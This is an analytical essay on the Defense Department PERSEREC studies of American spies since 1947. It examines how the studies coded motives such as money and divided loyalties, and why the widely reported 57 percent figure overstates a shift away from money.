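# Motives of American spies since the Cold War: money, ideology and divided loyalties

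## What did the PERSEREC studies count, and how?

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Defense Department, has kept a database since the late 1980s of American citizens who spied against the United States or tried to. It has published four studies of the people in the database. The studies are among the few public attempts to count how many Americans spied for each motive, such as money or loyalty to another country.

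Divided loyalties, PERSEREC's term for a commitment to another country or cause that a person puts before the United States, became a more common motive among people who began spying after 1990. The best-known figure, 57 percent, overstates the rise. It comes from the third study, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* by Katherine Herbig (2008), and covers only the 14 recent spies for whom the researchers found a single motive. The fourth study, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), included nearly twice as many recent spies and found that money was again as common a motive as divided loyalties, or slightly more common. Both studies draw on the same database, so their results differ because of which spies it included at the time and how the researchers classified and counted motives.

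### The database and its four reports

PERSEREC exists because of John Walker, a Navy radioman with access to codes who sold secrets to the Soviet Union for nearly two decades. He recruited a friend, his brother and his son, and tried to recruit his daughter. He was one of 11 Americans arrested for espionage in 1985. PERSEREC's director later called that a record year, although *Decade of the Spy*, a history of the period's cases, lists 12 reported cases for 1984. A commission under General Richard Stilwell reviewed the Defense Department's security, found hardly any research on espionage to guide it, and recommended that the department start some. The department set up PERSEREC in 1986.

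The first report was *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* by Suzanne Wood and Martin Wiskoff (1992). Herbig and Wiskoff's *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* followed in 2002. Herbig then wrote two more reports, and the counting rules changed a little from each report to the next.

| Report | People | Years covered | Main comparison | What changed |
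|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and Wiskoff, 1992 | 117 | 1945–1990 | Types of spy, such as soldiers and civilians | Three criteria for inclusion |
| Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002 | 150 | 1947–2001 | Types of spy | Wartime cases moved out; plea bargains added |
| Herbig, 2008 | 173 | 1947–2007 | When the spying began | Unregistered foreign agents added |
| Herbig, 2017 | 209 | 1947–2015 | When the spying began | Leaks, export violations and economic espionage treated as types of espionage |

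### Who is in it

A person now enters the database by meeting any one of five criteria:

1. A court convicted the person of espionage, of attempting it or of conspiring to commit it, or the person admitted intending it.
2. Prosecutors brought an espionage case, but the person committed suicide before the trial or sentencing was over.
3. Clear evidence of actual or attempted espionage exists, but nobody prosecuted. The person may have defected or died early in the investigation, or the authorities may have settled the matter with retirement, immunity, an exchange or a military discharge.
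4. Clear evidence exists and the person first faced espionage-related charges, but a plea bargain replaced them with another offense, such as mishandling classified documents.
5. Prosecutors charged the person with acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign power, and there is evidence that the person collected information and passed it on, or tried or meant to.

The database excludes people who were merely careless with classified papers. When it held 150 people and only the first four criteria applied, Herbig and Wiskoff reported that 114 met the first, 4 the second, 14 the third and 18 the fourth. About a quarter were therefore included for some reason other than a conviction or admission of espionage.

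The fifth criterion followed a rise in foreign-agent charges. From 2001 on, twice as many people faced that charge as in any earlier decade. Herbig suggests that this may be because the foreign-agent law requires less strict proof of what the accused knew and intended than the espionage statutes do. The new criterion adds some people the database would otherwise have missed, which makes the criteria for recent spies somewhat broader than those in the first report.

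Not everyone in the database was therefore convicted of spying. Of the 209 people in the 2017 report, 21 had cases that ended without a prison sentence at trial. Eight defected, four killed themselves, three received immunity, one died and one was exchanged for another prisoner. The remaining four went free, usually because of misconduct or failure by the prosecutors.

Katrina Leung, a Los Angeles businesswoman, informed on China for the FBI for about two decades and had a long affair with her FBI handler, James J. Smith. In 2003 prosecutors charged her over classified papers she had allegedly copied from Smith's briefcase. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2005 because prosecutors had put a term in Smith's plea bargain that kept him from talking to her lawyers. Leung later pleaded guilty to a tax offense and to lying to the FBI, but no court decided whether she had spied for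 China.

Everyone in the database is a US citizen, some of them naturalized, because PERSEREC studies how people betray their own country's trust. As a result, the database can include one member of a conspiracy and omit another. Tai Shen Kuo, a naturalized citizen born in Taiwan, bought Pentagon information for a Chinese handler, and Yu Xin Kang carried it to Beijing for Kuo. Both went to prison, but only Kuo is in the database because Kang is a Chinese national. The studies therefore offer no figures on foreign nationals who spy while working in the United States, which matters for any employer with an international staff.

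Not everyone in the database had a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information. The government grants a clearance after a background investigation, which officials weigh against 13 guidelines on matters such as debt, drug use, allegiance and foreign influence. In Herbig's 2008 report, 37 percent of those who began spying after 1990 had no clearance. Some stole what they passed on or relied on someone else's access, and others passed on material that was sensitive but unclassified.

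The cases also differ in what the spies passed on. In classic espionage, a person gives protected national security information to a foreign government, as Walker did. Economic espionage is the theft of trade secrets, valuable information that a company keeps private, for the benefit of a foreign government or its agents. Dongfan Chung, who took proprietary papers on weapons systems from Boeing and sent material to China, went to prison for economic espionage. A private laboratory usually has more trade secrets than government secrets to lose, and the database covers trade-secret theft less fully than its size suggests. Classic espionage accounts for about 95 percent of the people who began before 1990 and 78 percent of those who began later. The later group's other cases include economic espionage, leaks to the press, export violations and foreign-agent cases. Herbig lists this broader mix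 among the reasons divided loyalties appear to have risen.

### What the public record leaves out

The researchers worked from newspapers, biographies, published case histories and court papers. They looked in classified investigative files to fill some gaps, but the published reports use only unclassified information. PERSEREC chose this approach so that it could distribute the results widely, but the data are incomplete as a result. In the 2017 report, education level is unknown for 27 of the 67 most recent spies, and 13 of those 27 are naturalized citizens, whose schooling abroad is hard to trace. The tables combine "no" and "unknown" in one row for foreign relatives and similar ties.

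A larger gap is the absence of spies who were never caught and those the government caught but dealt with secretly. Under a secret 1954 agreement, the CIA alone decided whether to refer employees suspected of crimes, including espionage, to the Justice Department. Newspapers reported on few spies from the intelligence agencies in those years. President Ford ended the agreement in 1976. The Carter administration then began to prosecute spies in earnest, and new laws in 1978 and 1980 made it easier to do so without revealing secrets in court. Herbig and Wiskoff consider changes in prosecution policy the main factor in the apparent rises and falls in American spying. Differences between the 1960s and the 1980s therefore partly reflect how willing the government was to make cases public.

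### Sorting people by when they began

Since 2008 the reports have grouped people by when they began spying, not when they were arrested, into three cohorts: 1947–1979, 1980–1989, and 1990 onward. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at an Army arsenal, belongs in the first cohort because he began passing documents to Israel in 1979, although the FBI did not arrest him until 2008. Herbig reasons that the circumstances of a period shape a person's decision to spy, so the date to record is when the person made that decision. The 1980s are a separate cohort because so many people started then, including a good number of young servicemen whom the authorities stopped before they had passed anything.

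This choice is sensible for studying motive, but it means that a cohort can always grow as more spies are discovered. A spy who began in 1995 and is discovered in 2030 will change the figures for the 1990s. Between the 2008 and 2017 reports, the first cohort grew from 66 people to 68, the second from 70 to 74, and the third from 37 to 67. Most of the people added were therefore recent spies, and the 2008 findings about that group were based on just over half as many people as the 2017 findings.

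### Turning a motive into a number

The coders read each person's file and list every motive for which they find evidence. If they find only one, they record it as the sole motive. If they find several, they name one as primary and rank the others as secondary or tertiary. They try to capture the motive at the time the spying began, and they prefer evidence from the period of the crime to what the spy said after being caught, when most offenders see themselves more favorably. For some people, only the later explanation is available.

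There are seven categories of motive. Money covers need and greed. Divided loyalties covers attachment to another country or to a cause, and it replaced a narrower category that the 1992 report called ideology. Disgruntlement is resentment, usually over treatment at work, and ingratiation is the wish to please someone, such as a lover or a handler. Coercion includes blackmail and threats to relatives. The last two are thrills and recognition, and recognition includes ego and ambition.

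Kuo, the businessman who bought Pentagon information for China, shows what the ranking does. Herbig puts money first among his motives, then divided loyalties to China, then the thrill of a double life. Three different counts are possible from there:

- Count only sole motives, and Kuo disappears, because he had three.
- Count strong motives, meaning each person's sole or primary one, and he appears once, under money.
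- Count every motive of any rank, and he appears three times, once of them under divided loyalties.

All three counts are legitimate, but readers can't interpret a percentage unless they know which count it comes from. The choice matters most for the recent cohort. In the 2017 report, 44 of the 68 people in the first cohort had a sole motive, compared with 22 of the 67 in the third, so a count of sole motives leaves out two-thirds of the recent spies. It is hard to say whether recent spies had more mixed motives or only left a fuller public record for the coders to read.

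Coding motives at the start of the spying also misses cases where money became a motive later. Herbig and Wiskoff found 17 people who admitted that they began for another reason but came to continue for the money. Handlers encourage this by pressing payment on new spies who say they do not want it.

Herbig calls the ranking of motives "necessarily a subjective judgment", since it relies on written sources and not on interviews. Several coders did the work over the years. They had a detailed codebook, but they still had to judge whether a man who was in debt, angry at his employer and fond of another country acted mainly for money, out of anger or out of attachment to that country.

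All the reports use only descriptive statistics, counting people and comparing shares, because Herbig judges that there are too few cases for anything more sophisticated. The database has no comparison group of similar employees who did not spy, so by itself it cannot show that any trait makes spying more likely. Recoding one person can change a percentage by about one and a half points in the 2017 report's recent cohort of 67, and by about seven points in the group of 14 used for the 57 percent figure.

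## Did divided loyalties overtake money as the leading motive?

Divided loyalties overtook money in the 2008 figures, by 17 people to 10. In the 2017 figures the two were practically tied, with money the strong motive of 25 of the 67 recent spies and divided loyalties of 24. Both reports show that divided loyalties were more common among people who began spying after 1990 than among those who began earlier.

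The number that made the 2008 report famous is none of these.

### Where the 57 percent came from

In the executive summary of the 2008 report, Herbig wrote that since 1990 "57% of Americans were motivated solely by divided loyalties". But that percentage covers only the 14 recent spies for whom the coders found a single motive, 8 of whom acted from divided loyalties. The other 23 had several motives. Of all 37 recent spies, 22 percent were motivated solely by divided loyalties.

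Herbig discloses how many people her percentages are based on in the body of the report, with worked examples. Her summary includes only a clue, which few readers stop to work out. She writes there that only 7 percent spied solely for money and that this "represents one individual", which means the whole group has about 14 people.

The 14 recent spies with a sole motive were also an odd basis for a headline, because such spies made up 65 percent of the first cohort but only 38 percent of the recent one. Among the other 23 people in the recent cohort, who had several motives, the coders ranked divided loyalties first for 9 and money first for 9. The 2008 lead for divided loyalties came entirely from the people with one motive, 8 of whom acted from divided loyalties and 1 for money.

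A count of strong motives (sole or primary) avoids the problem, because it puts every person in exactly one place. On that count 17 of the 37 recent spies acted mainly from divided loyalties, 10 for money, 6 out of disgruntlement and 4 from ingratiation. Before 1990 money had led by a much wider margin, 77 people to 22, out of 136. So divided loyalties went from 16 percent of spies to 46 percent. That is a large change, and it would have made a perfectly good headline. (By coincidence, 77 of 136 is also 57 percent, so the famous number would have been right as the share of earlier spies who acted mainly for money.)

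Even a lead of 17 to 10 could be due to chance, since 27 tosses of a fair coin will split at least that unevenly about one time in four. The lead would also have reversed if the coders had classified four of the 17 under money instead.

The 57 percent figure is even less certain. If the 14 people were a random sample from a much larger population of spies with one motive, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share who acted from divided loyalties would run from about 33 to 79 percent. This interval uses Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

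That interval gives only a rough idea of how little 14 cases can establish, because they are not a random sample. They involve people who were caught, whose cases became public, and in whose files the coders found only one motive. The cases are also not independent. Five of the recent spies in the 2008 report belonged to a single Cuban network, Red Avispa, and one decision in Havana could add several people with similar motives to the database at once. The formula does not account for these problems, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

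### How the press reported it

The best early news story, from the Associated Press (2008), correctly gave the 17 and the 10 out of 37, compared them with the 77 and 22 from before 1990, and reported Herbig's warning that the 11 people who had begun spying since 2000 were too few to establish a trend. Its weak point was calling the category "ideology", since the category also covers simple attachment to another country.

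The New York Times, by contrast, described these spies as acting from "patriotic, as opposed to ideological" loyalty to a foreign country, according to an excerpt in History News Network's *A Spy's Motivation*. The newspaper called divided loyalty "the dominant motive" and put it at about half of all cases since 1990, a fair rounding of 46 percent. It also quoted Joel Brenner, then the top counterintelligence official in the office of the director of national intelligence, who said that the country had not seen dual loyalty on such a scale since the Revolution, a comparison based on 17 people in about 17 years.

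The 57 percent figure also spread through a Los Angeles Times comment piece by James Bamford, who has written two books on the National Security Agency. The piece was reprinted as The Moscow Times' *A New Style of Turncoat*. Bamford called the change in motive the biggest change in espionage and gave the figure without saying what group it was a percentage of. He had quoted Herbig's summary accurately, so the fault lies with the summary. ClearanceJobs' *A New Style of Turncoat*, a blog post about the article for readers interested in security clearances, repeated the figure the same way.

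Bamford presented Lawrence Franklin, a Pentagon analyst who shared classified information with Israeli contacts hoping to harden American policy toward Iran, as the model of the new kind of spy. But in a passage that Bamford quotes, Herbig writes that Franklin had other motives too, including wanting a job at the National Security Council. Because he had several motives, Franklin can't be one of the 8 people behind the 57 percent.

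The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter Secrecy News, which had obtained the report, opened with money instead. It wrote that financial incentives were playing "a diminishing role" and quoted the finding that 80 percent of recent spies had received no payment. That figure also lacks a stated base, which matters because Herbig knew the payment for only 27 of the 37 spies.

### The 2017 recount

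In the next report, the recent cohort had grown to 67 people and the leading motive had changed. Herbig now wrote that money was the most common motive, though less dominant than before, and that divided loyalties "rivaled money". The table compares the two reports' findings for people who began spying in 1990 or later.

| How motives are counted | Divided loyalties, 2008 | Money, 2008 | Divided loyalties, 2017 | Money, 2017 |
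|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole motive | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 9 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Primary among several | 9 of 23 | 9 of 23 | 15 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Strong motive (sole or primary) | 17 of 37 | 10 of 37 | 24 of 67 | 25 of 67 |
| Motive of any rank | 20 of 37 | no figure | 30 of 67 | 37 of 67 |

In the 2017 figures, the leading motive depends on which motives are counted. Divided loyalties lead by two people among sole motives, but money leads by one among strong motives and by seven when minor motives are included. The last gap is wider because money was a lesser motive for 12 recent spies, while divided loyalties were a lesser motive for 6, including Kuo, the businessman who bought Pentagon information for China. Repeating the 2008 headline calculation with the newer data gives 41 percent (9 divided by 22).

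The recent cohort grew by 30 people between Herbig's 2008 and 2017 reports. The number of people with money as a strong motive rose by 15, about twice the increase of 7 for divided loyalties. The totals for disgruntlement, ingratiation and recognition rose by 4, 3 and 1. The change was sharpest among people with one motive. Herbig counted one recent spy who acted only for money in 2008 and seven in 2017.

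These net changes are not quite the same as the motives of 30 new people. The number of recent spies who acted solely out of disgruntlement fell from three to two, so the coders must have reclassified or removed at least one person. Other changes may have cancelled each other out. Herbig also covered a broader set of offenses in 2017, which may have brought in people with different motives from those in the older cases. Still, it would take a good deal of recoding to make the gains of 15 and 7 equal.

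Money was a motive for 55 percent of the 67 people in the recent cohort, and divided loyalties for 45 percent. Herbig's 2017 summary reports these as 28 and 22 percent of the cohort, but those are percentages of the 134 motives the coders recorded. This also affects the trend, because the coders recorded about 1.5 motives per person in the first cohort, 1.7 in the second and exactly 2 in the third. When people have more motives each, any one motive tends to make up a smaller share of the total, even if just as many people hold it. Money fell from 41 percent of motives in the first cohort to 28 percent in the third, while the share of people for whom money was a motive fell from 60 percent to 55.

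The share of all recent spies with divided loyalties as a strong motive fell from 46 percent to 36 percent in nine years. The headline figures in the two summaries make the decline look larger, from 57 percent to 22 percent, because they are not calculated on the same basis.

### The rise is firmer than the lead

Accounts of these reports tend to confuse the claim that divided loyalties rose as a motive with the claim that they are the leading one. The evidence for the rise is much better, and simple arithmetic is enough to see why.

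In 2017 money led divided loyalties by 25 people to 24. If the coders had put one of the 25 under divided loyalties instead, the order would have reversed. A second team of coders reading the same files would very likely disagree with the first about several people.

Of the 142 people who began spying before 1990, 28 (20 percent) acted mainly from divided loyalties. Of the 67 who began later, 24 (36 percent) did, 11 more than the roughly 13 expected at the earlier rate. To erase this rise, the coders would have to have wrongly classified 11 of the 24 as acting mainly from divided loyalties, with no errors in the other direction.

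Divided loyalties became more common by all three counts, although the leading motive depends on the count used. Among people with a sole motive, the share motivated by divided loyalties rose from 14 percent before 1990 to 41 percent since. The share of all people with divided loyalties as a motive of any rank rose from 25 percent to 45 percent.

The size of the increase is less certain. For strong motives the difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 29, though the earlier warning about treating known spies as a random sample applies here too. The difference was 30 points in the 2008 report, and it fell by almost half when the number of recent cases nearly doubled. The result also depends partly on the 1980s, when divided loyalties were at their lowest. Compared with the 1947–1979 cohort alone, the rise is from 22 percent to 36, and the lower end of the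 interval is about zero. A rise is still the best reading of the evidence, but a few dozen more cases could make it look considerably smaller.

### Money fell mainly from its 1980s peak

In 2008, Herbig also reported that money had faded as a motive, and even suggested that "possibly the state of American values has improved". By the 2017 count, money was the strong motive for 44 percent of people who began spying between 1947 and 1979, 63 percent of those who began in the 1980s, and 37 percent of those who began since 1990.

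The share of spies motivated by money fell 26 points from its 1980s level, but only 7 points from that of the earlier cohort. At the earlier cohort's rate, the recent cohort would have included about 30 such spies instead of 25. A difference of five people is too small to support conclusions about national values.

The 1980s were unusual. Many young enlisted men tried to sell something to the Soviet Union in those years, mostly for cash and often ineptly. In the breakdown by decade that Herbig and Wiskoff published in 2002, money made up about a third of the recorded motives for the 1950s, 52 percent for the 1980s and 21 percent for the 1990s. Divided loyalties fell from 25 percent in the 1950s to 8 percent in the 1980s, then rose to 31 percent in the 1990s. The figures for the 1950s and 1990s are based on only 20 and 33 recorded motives, but they suggest that the change after 1990 was partly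 a return to an older pattern.

They also show that the 2008 finding was less new than the coverage implied. Herbig and Wiskoff had already reported in 2002 that divided loyalties motivated half of the 1990s spies who had a single motive. That group was even smaller, drawn from about 20 people, and the finding appeared near the end of a summary that elsewhere described money as growing in importance.

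### Unpaid spies and spies who did not want money

Much of the belief that money stopped mattering comes from the payment figures. In 2008 Herbig reported that 22 of the 27 recent spies whose payments were known (81 percent) had received nothing. The share was 34 percent among those who began before 1980 and 59 percent among those who began in the 1980s. Apparently none of the 11 who had begun since 2000 had been paid.

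The figures became less extreme as more cases were added. The 2017 report gives payment information for 50 of the recent spies, of whom 34 (68 percent) received nothing. Of the other 16, four received less than $10,000, nine received between $10,000 and $100,000, and three received more than that. Nobody who began after 1990 is known to have made a million dollars, but four earlier spies did, including Walker and Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of American agents to Moscow.

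These figures are evidence of how well spying pays, but weak evidence of what spies want, because a person can spy for money and never receive any. Brian Regan, an Air Force intelligence analyst with more than $50,000 in credit card debt, drafted letters to Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi offering satellite intelligence for $13 million. He buried some 20,000 pages of documents, CDs and videotapes in state parks in Virginia and Maryland. The authorities arrested him in August 2001 as he was boarding a flight to Switzerland, before he had sold anything. Herbig still uses his case to illustrate spying for money.

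His case was not rare. Across all three cohorts, Herbig counts 94 people who received no payment. The authorities intercepted 46 of them before they could hand anything over and collect. Another 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties and did not ask for money. The other 24 fit neither description. So only about a quarter of the unpaid spies are known to have been uninterested in payment. Of the 11 people who began spying after 2000 and apparently received nothing, five had hoped for money.

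Failed spies may have been more likely than successful ones to be motivated by money. In Herbig and Wiskoff's 2002 study, money was a motive for 34 of the 39 people (87 percent) whom the authorities stopped before they passed any information, compared with 63 percent of the 111 who passed something. A count of spies who were paid would therefore miss many who were motivated by money.

Accepting payment also does not prove that a spy began for money. Stan Taylor and Daniel Snow, two researchers at Brigham Young University, explain that handlers press payment on new spies because taking cash and signing a receipt creates something like a contract, which gives the handler a hold that shared beliefs do not. In discussing ideology, they describe Jonathan Pollard, a Navy analyst who seems to have begun passing secrets to Israel out of Zionist sympathy and was soon attracted by a promised $30,000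 a year.

### A second count of Cold War spies

Taylor and Snow (1997) provide a partial check on PERSEREC's coding. In *Cold War Spies*, they compiled their own list of 139 Americans officially charged by the government with spying from the 1940s to 1996, and assigned each a primary motive. Money was the motive in 55.4 percent of cases, ideology in 23.7 percent, ingratiation in 5.8 percent and disgruntlement in 2.9 percent. The remaining 12.2 percent had various other motives, such as fantasy and ego. Taylor and Snow counted a case under money if the person was seeking money, even if the arrest came before any payment.

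Taylor and Snow's figure for money is close to PERSEREC's. They count 77 of 139 people (55.4 percent) as acting mainly for money, and PERSEREC also counts 77 among those who began before 1990, out of 142 in the latest version. The two groups of 77 can't be identical, since Taylor and Snow include some people who started in the 1990s, but both teams, working from different lists, concluded that a little over half of Cold War spies acted mainly for money.

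The check is only partly independent. Taylor and Snow relied on public information, and they acknowledge that they could not have done their research without the work of PERSEREC and the Defense Department's security institute, whose case summaries were their only data on some spies. If those summaries described a spy as greedy, both teams would have tended to code him that way.

The counts are further apart on other motives. Ideology is more common in Taylor and Snow's list than divided loyalties are among PERSEREC's earlier spies (24 percent against 20), although "ideology" sounds like the narrower term. This is partly because Taylor and Snow include the atomic spies of the 1940s, such as Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, and code them as ideological, while PERSEREC keeps its wartime cases in a separate database. The counts differ more on disgruntlement, which is evidently harder to agree on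 than money. Taylor and Snow made it the primary motive of 4 people in 139, while PERSEREC counted it as the strong motive of 17 in 142 before 1990.

Robert Kim, a naturalized American born in South Korea, worked as a civilian computer specialist for naval intelligence and passed classified documents to a South Korean naval attaché. Taylor and Snow list him among the few recent spies who acted from ideology, but in a postscript to the same article, added after Kim's arrest, they write that money seems to have been his main motive. Herbig later used him as an example of divided loyalties. Since Taylor and Snow put one spy in two categories within 25 pages, a difference of one person between money and divided loyalties cannot show which motive was more common.

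Their conclusion about the trend has not held up well. Writing in 1997, they judged that ideology had "almost disappeared" as a motive over the previous 15 years. They found only six people since 1980 who had begun spying for ideological reasons, and they urged counterintelligence officers to look harder for spies who wanted money. By then Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, had been working for Cuban intelligence for more than a decade because she opposed American policy. Their count missed her because the FBI did not arrest her until 2001.

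PERSEREC's own totals for the two older cohorts have moved the same way. Those cohorts grew by six people between the 2008 and 2017 reports, as PERSEREC added some who had only just come to light and others about whom better information had become available. The number who acted mainly for money stayed at 77, while the number who acted mainly from divided loyalties rose from 22 to 28, accounting for the whole net increase.

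Spies with divided loyalties might plausibly surface late. Anyone who wants to sell secrets has to find a buyer, which is dangerous. Taylor and Snow counted at least 16 people since 1976 who telephoned or walked into the Soviet Embassy with something to sell, and whom the FBI arrested after intercepting the approach and posing as the buyer. Someone whom a foreign service recruits through shared convictions, and who takes no money, doesn't have to find a buyer and has no sudden wealth to explain. If this is right, later discoveries will shift the figures for the 1990s and 2000s toward divided loyalties and break the tie in the 2017 report. But six people are very few to base a rule on, and the 30 added to the recent cohort over the same nine years leaned toward money.

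## What does "divided loyalties" include, and is it the same as ideology?

News reports on the 2008 study described spies with divided loyalties as ideologues or as patriots, and each description fits some of them. PERSEREC uses the label for attachment to a country the spy comes from, commitment to a political or religious cause, and sympathy for an ally or a people with whom the spy has no family link. It has never published a full breakdown, so a rise in divided loyalties could be a rise in any of the three.

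### The definition and what it merges

In 2008 Herbig defined divided loyalties as acting on an allegiance to a foreign country or cause held "in addition to or in preference to" allegiance to the United States. Her 2017 definition was people's commitment to "another country or cause that they put before the United States". Her examples were support for terrorist groups, other nations, and ideological systems such as Communism.

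The 2008 and 2017 definitions of divided loyalties probably cover the same people, although their wording differs. The 2008 wording includes someone who is loyal to two countries and sees no conflict between them, while the 2017 wording, taken literally, excludes that person because they put neither country first. But Herbig uses the term more broadly later in the 2017 report, where she describes people with divided loyalties as feeling allegiance to more than one country, ideology, cause or group.

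The 2008 report comes closest to a breakdown in its discussion of security concerns. The coders recorded whether each person had shown allegiance to another country or cause, and Herbig reports how many of those who had were committed to Communism. The last two rows of the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction and division.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
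| People in the cohort | 66 | 70 | 37 |
| Allegiance to another country or cause | 14 | 15 | 17 |
| Committed to Communism | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Other allegiances | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Other allegiances, share of cohort | 8% | 17% | 32% |

Communism accounted for 14 percent of spies both in the early Cold War and after 1990, so all the growth between those two cohorts came from other allegiances.

Some of those other allegiances were also ideological. Four people in the recent cohort tried to spy for Al Qaeda or similar groups. If the coders recorded all four as committed to a cause, then causes account for 9 of the 37 recent spies (24 percent), and countries and peoples account for 8 (22 percent). In the earliest cohort, causes would account for 14 percent and countries and peoples for 8 percent, assuming that none of the five people with other allegiances was serving a cause. On these assumptions,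 both became more common, but "a shift to ideology" describes less than half of the combined increase.

This is a rough estimate. The coders recorded allegiance separately from motive, and they counted 17 recent spies who had shown an allegiance but 20 who had divided loyalties among their motives. Deciding whether a spy was loyal to a cause or a country also takes judgment. Of the seven recent spies in the 2008 report who worked for Cuba or North Korea, the coders classed five as Communists. A Cuban American who spies for Havana may be devoted to Cuba, to its revolution or to both, and it is rarely possible to tell which from newspaper stories and court papers.

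Merging the three hides differences that matter for preventing spying. Someone attached to a home country may have relatives there, whom a security officer can ask about, while someone committed to a cause may have no foreign ties but may have argued about politics at work for years. An employer worried about staff who are loyal to another state can't learn from the published figures how many spies acted from that loyalty. The label doesn't identify immigrants either, since 13 of the 30 recent spies in the 2017 report whose motives included divided loyalties were born in the United States.

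The merging also confuses the explanation for the trend. Herbig attributes the rise partly to the growing number of people with ties to foreign nations in jobs with access to sensitive information. That could explain more attachment to foreign countries, but not why an American with no Cuban relatives would work for Fidel Castro.

### Seven spies and one label

Robert Kim, the naval intelligence computer specialist who passed documents to a South Korean attaché, is Herbig's example of a spy with many ties to another country. Kim volunteered his services to South Korean officials. He was also working with his brother on a plan to copy a military computer system and sell it to the South Korean government, and had taken out export licenses for it. Both loyalty and business gave him reason to help South Korea, which may be why Taylor and Snow put him in two categories. Many South Koreans treated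 him as a patriot and took up collections to pay him a salary for his years in prison.

Ben-Ami Kadish, an Army arsenal engineer who spied for Israel, was attached to a country where he was not born. He was born in Connecticut but grew up in British Palestine from the age of four and fought for Israeli independence. According to Herbig, Yosef Yagur, a science adviser at the Israeli consulate in New York, telephoned Kadish between 1979 and 1985 with the titles of documents he wanted. Kadish took them home from the arsenal's classified library, and Yagur photographed them in Kadish's basement. The documents included material on nuclear weapons. Kadish took no money, though there are hints that someone quietly looked after him later. A table that sorts spies by birthplace would correctly count him as American-born, but his birthplace doesn't explain why he spied.

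Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's Cuba analyst, is the usual example of an ideological spy. Her family had come from Puerto Rico, not Cuba. Cuban intelligence recruited her in graduate school, and she took the agency job at the Cubans' suggestion. Her colleagues noticed her scorn for American policy toward Cuba and other socialist governments in Latin America, according to Herbig, but security officials looked into it more than once and decided in her favor.

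Kendall Myers, who had access to classified information, and his wife Gwendolyn, who did not, spied for Cuba for three decades without pay. Herbig attributes their spying to ideological commitment to the Cuban revolution and its Communist government.

The label's parts overlap even in Montes's case. At her sentencing she said she had felt "morally obligated to help the island defend itself" against American efforts to impose a political system on Cuba. She was describing a small country under pressure from a large one, and a coder could reasonably have classed her motive as sympathy for a people.

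These three Cuban spies and Kadish had all begun spying by 1980, so they don't count toward the rise after 1990. They are easy to mistake for part of that trend because the FBI arrested them only between 2001 and 2009.

Frederick Hamilton, who does belong to the recent cohort, fits the "divided loyalties" label least well. He was a research technician for the Defense Intelligence Agency in the defense attaché's office in Lima, Peru. He gave Ecuadorian officials secret assessments of the Peruvian military because he believed this would avert a war between the two countries. In 2008 Herbig used his case to show that a spy can have divided loyalties without being a naturalized citizen with relatives or business connections abroad. She cited his concern for both countries and his weakness for flattery. But he wasn't putting Ecuador first in any ordinary sense, and wanting to prevent a war is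 a weak example of ideology. In 2017 she mentioned him instead among people who spied to ingratiate themselves with someone.

Tai Shen Kuo's loyalty to China came second to money, and it is hard to say how much loyalty there was. He was born in Taiwan, which China claims, and left for the United States on a tennis scholarship. He later made a business of introducing American companies to powerful Chinese officials. He seems to have understood that people find it easier to help an ally. He told his Pentagon source, Gregg Bergersen, that the information was going to Taiwan, and Bergersen believed him.

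### Leakers who acted for a cause

The definition could also cover people who gave secrets to the press or to campaigners for the sake of a principle. The 2017 report includes seven leakers, all in the recent cohort. The public tables do not show whether the coders put any of them under divided loyalties. Herbig's list of all 209 people, at the end of the report, gives dates and recipients but no motives. It lists the recipient for six of the seven leakers as "United States".

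Matthew Diaz, a Navy lawyer posted to the Guantanamo Bay detention center, had the clearest cause. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2004 that the detainees could challenge their detention in court, but the government would not give their names to lawyers who wanted to represent them. In January 2005 Diaz printed a list of 551 names, hid it in a valentine and mailed it to a civil rights lawyer in New York. A coder could say that Diaz put this cause before the United States, but he thought he was upholding American law.

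Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, sent WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents about American wars and diplomacy. Herbig describes disillusionment with the war, and sees "ego, idealism, and lack of judgment" underneath it. A coder could classify that description as divided loyalties, disgruntlement or recognition. Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI contract linguist, gave a blogger transcripts of wiretaps on the Israeli embassy, partly because he feared Israel would attack Iran. He told the judge he had believed he was acting in the interests of the American people.

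Herbig leaves out Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists documents on surveillance by the National Security Agency, because no court has tried or convicted him. That is a strange reason, since the database includes eight people who defected before anyone could prosecute them.

The leakers could have only a small effect on the trend. The four who most plausibly acted for a country or a cause are Diaz, Manning, Leibowitz and Lawrence Franklin, the Pentagon analyst who wanted a harder policy toward Iran. If the coders gave all four divided loyalties as their strong motive, leaving them out would lower the share of recent spies with that motive from 36 percent to 32, still above the 20 percent for people who began before 1990.

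### Spies who say they were only helping

Kadish told the judge that he had thought he was helping Israel without harming the United States. Kendall Myers said that he and his wife had wanted to help the Cuban people defend their revolution. Herbig notes that spies often talk this way, and suggests that they find it more comfortable to think of what they did as helping than as betraying.

Spies with quite different motives can claim to have acted out of loyalty. Rosario Ames helped her husband Aldrich, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, and Nathaniel Nicholson helped his imprisoned father. PERSEREC classifies their motive as ingratiation. Helping a person can be hard to separate from helping a country, because a foreign country usually reaches a spy through a handler whose job is to become a friend. A CIA study that Herbig quotes describes the bond between a spy and a handler as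 often "highly personal, intense, and emotional".

The case of Donald Keyser, a senior State Department official and an expert on China and Taiwan, shows how hard the two can be to separate. He became infatuated with Isabelle Cheng, a Taiwanese intelligence officer in Washington, and promised to answer anything she asked, "whether official or personal". He also claimed he had helped her because American policy was not being explained accurately to Taiwan. Herbig classes his main motive as ingratiation, which seems right, but without the love affair his explanation would sound much like Hamilton's.

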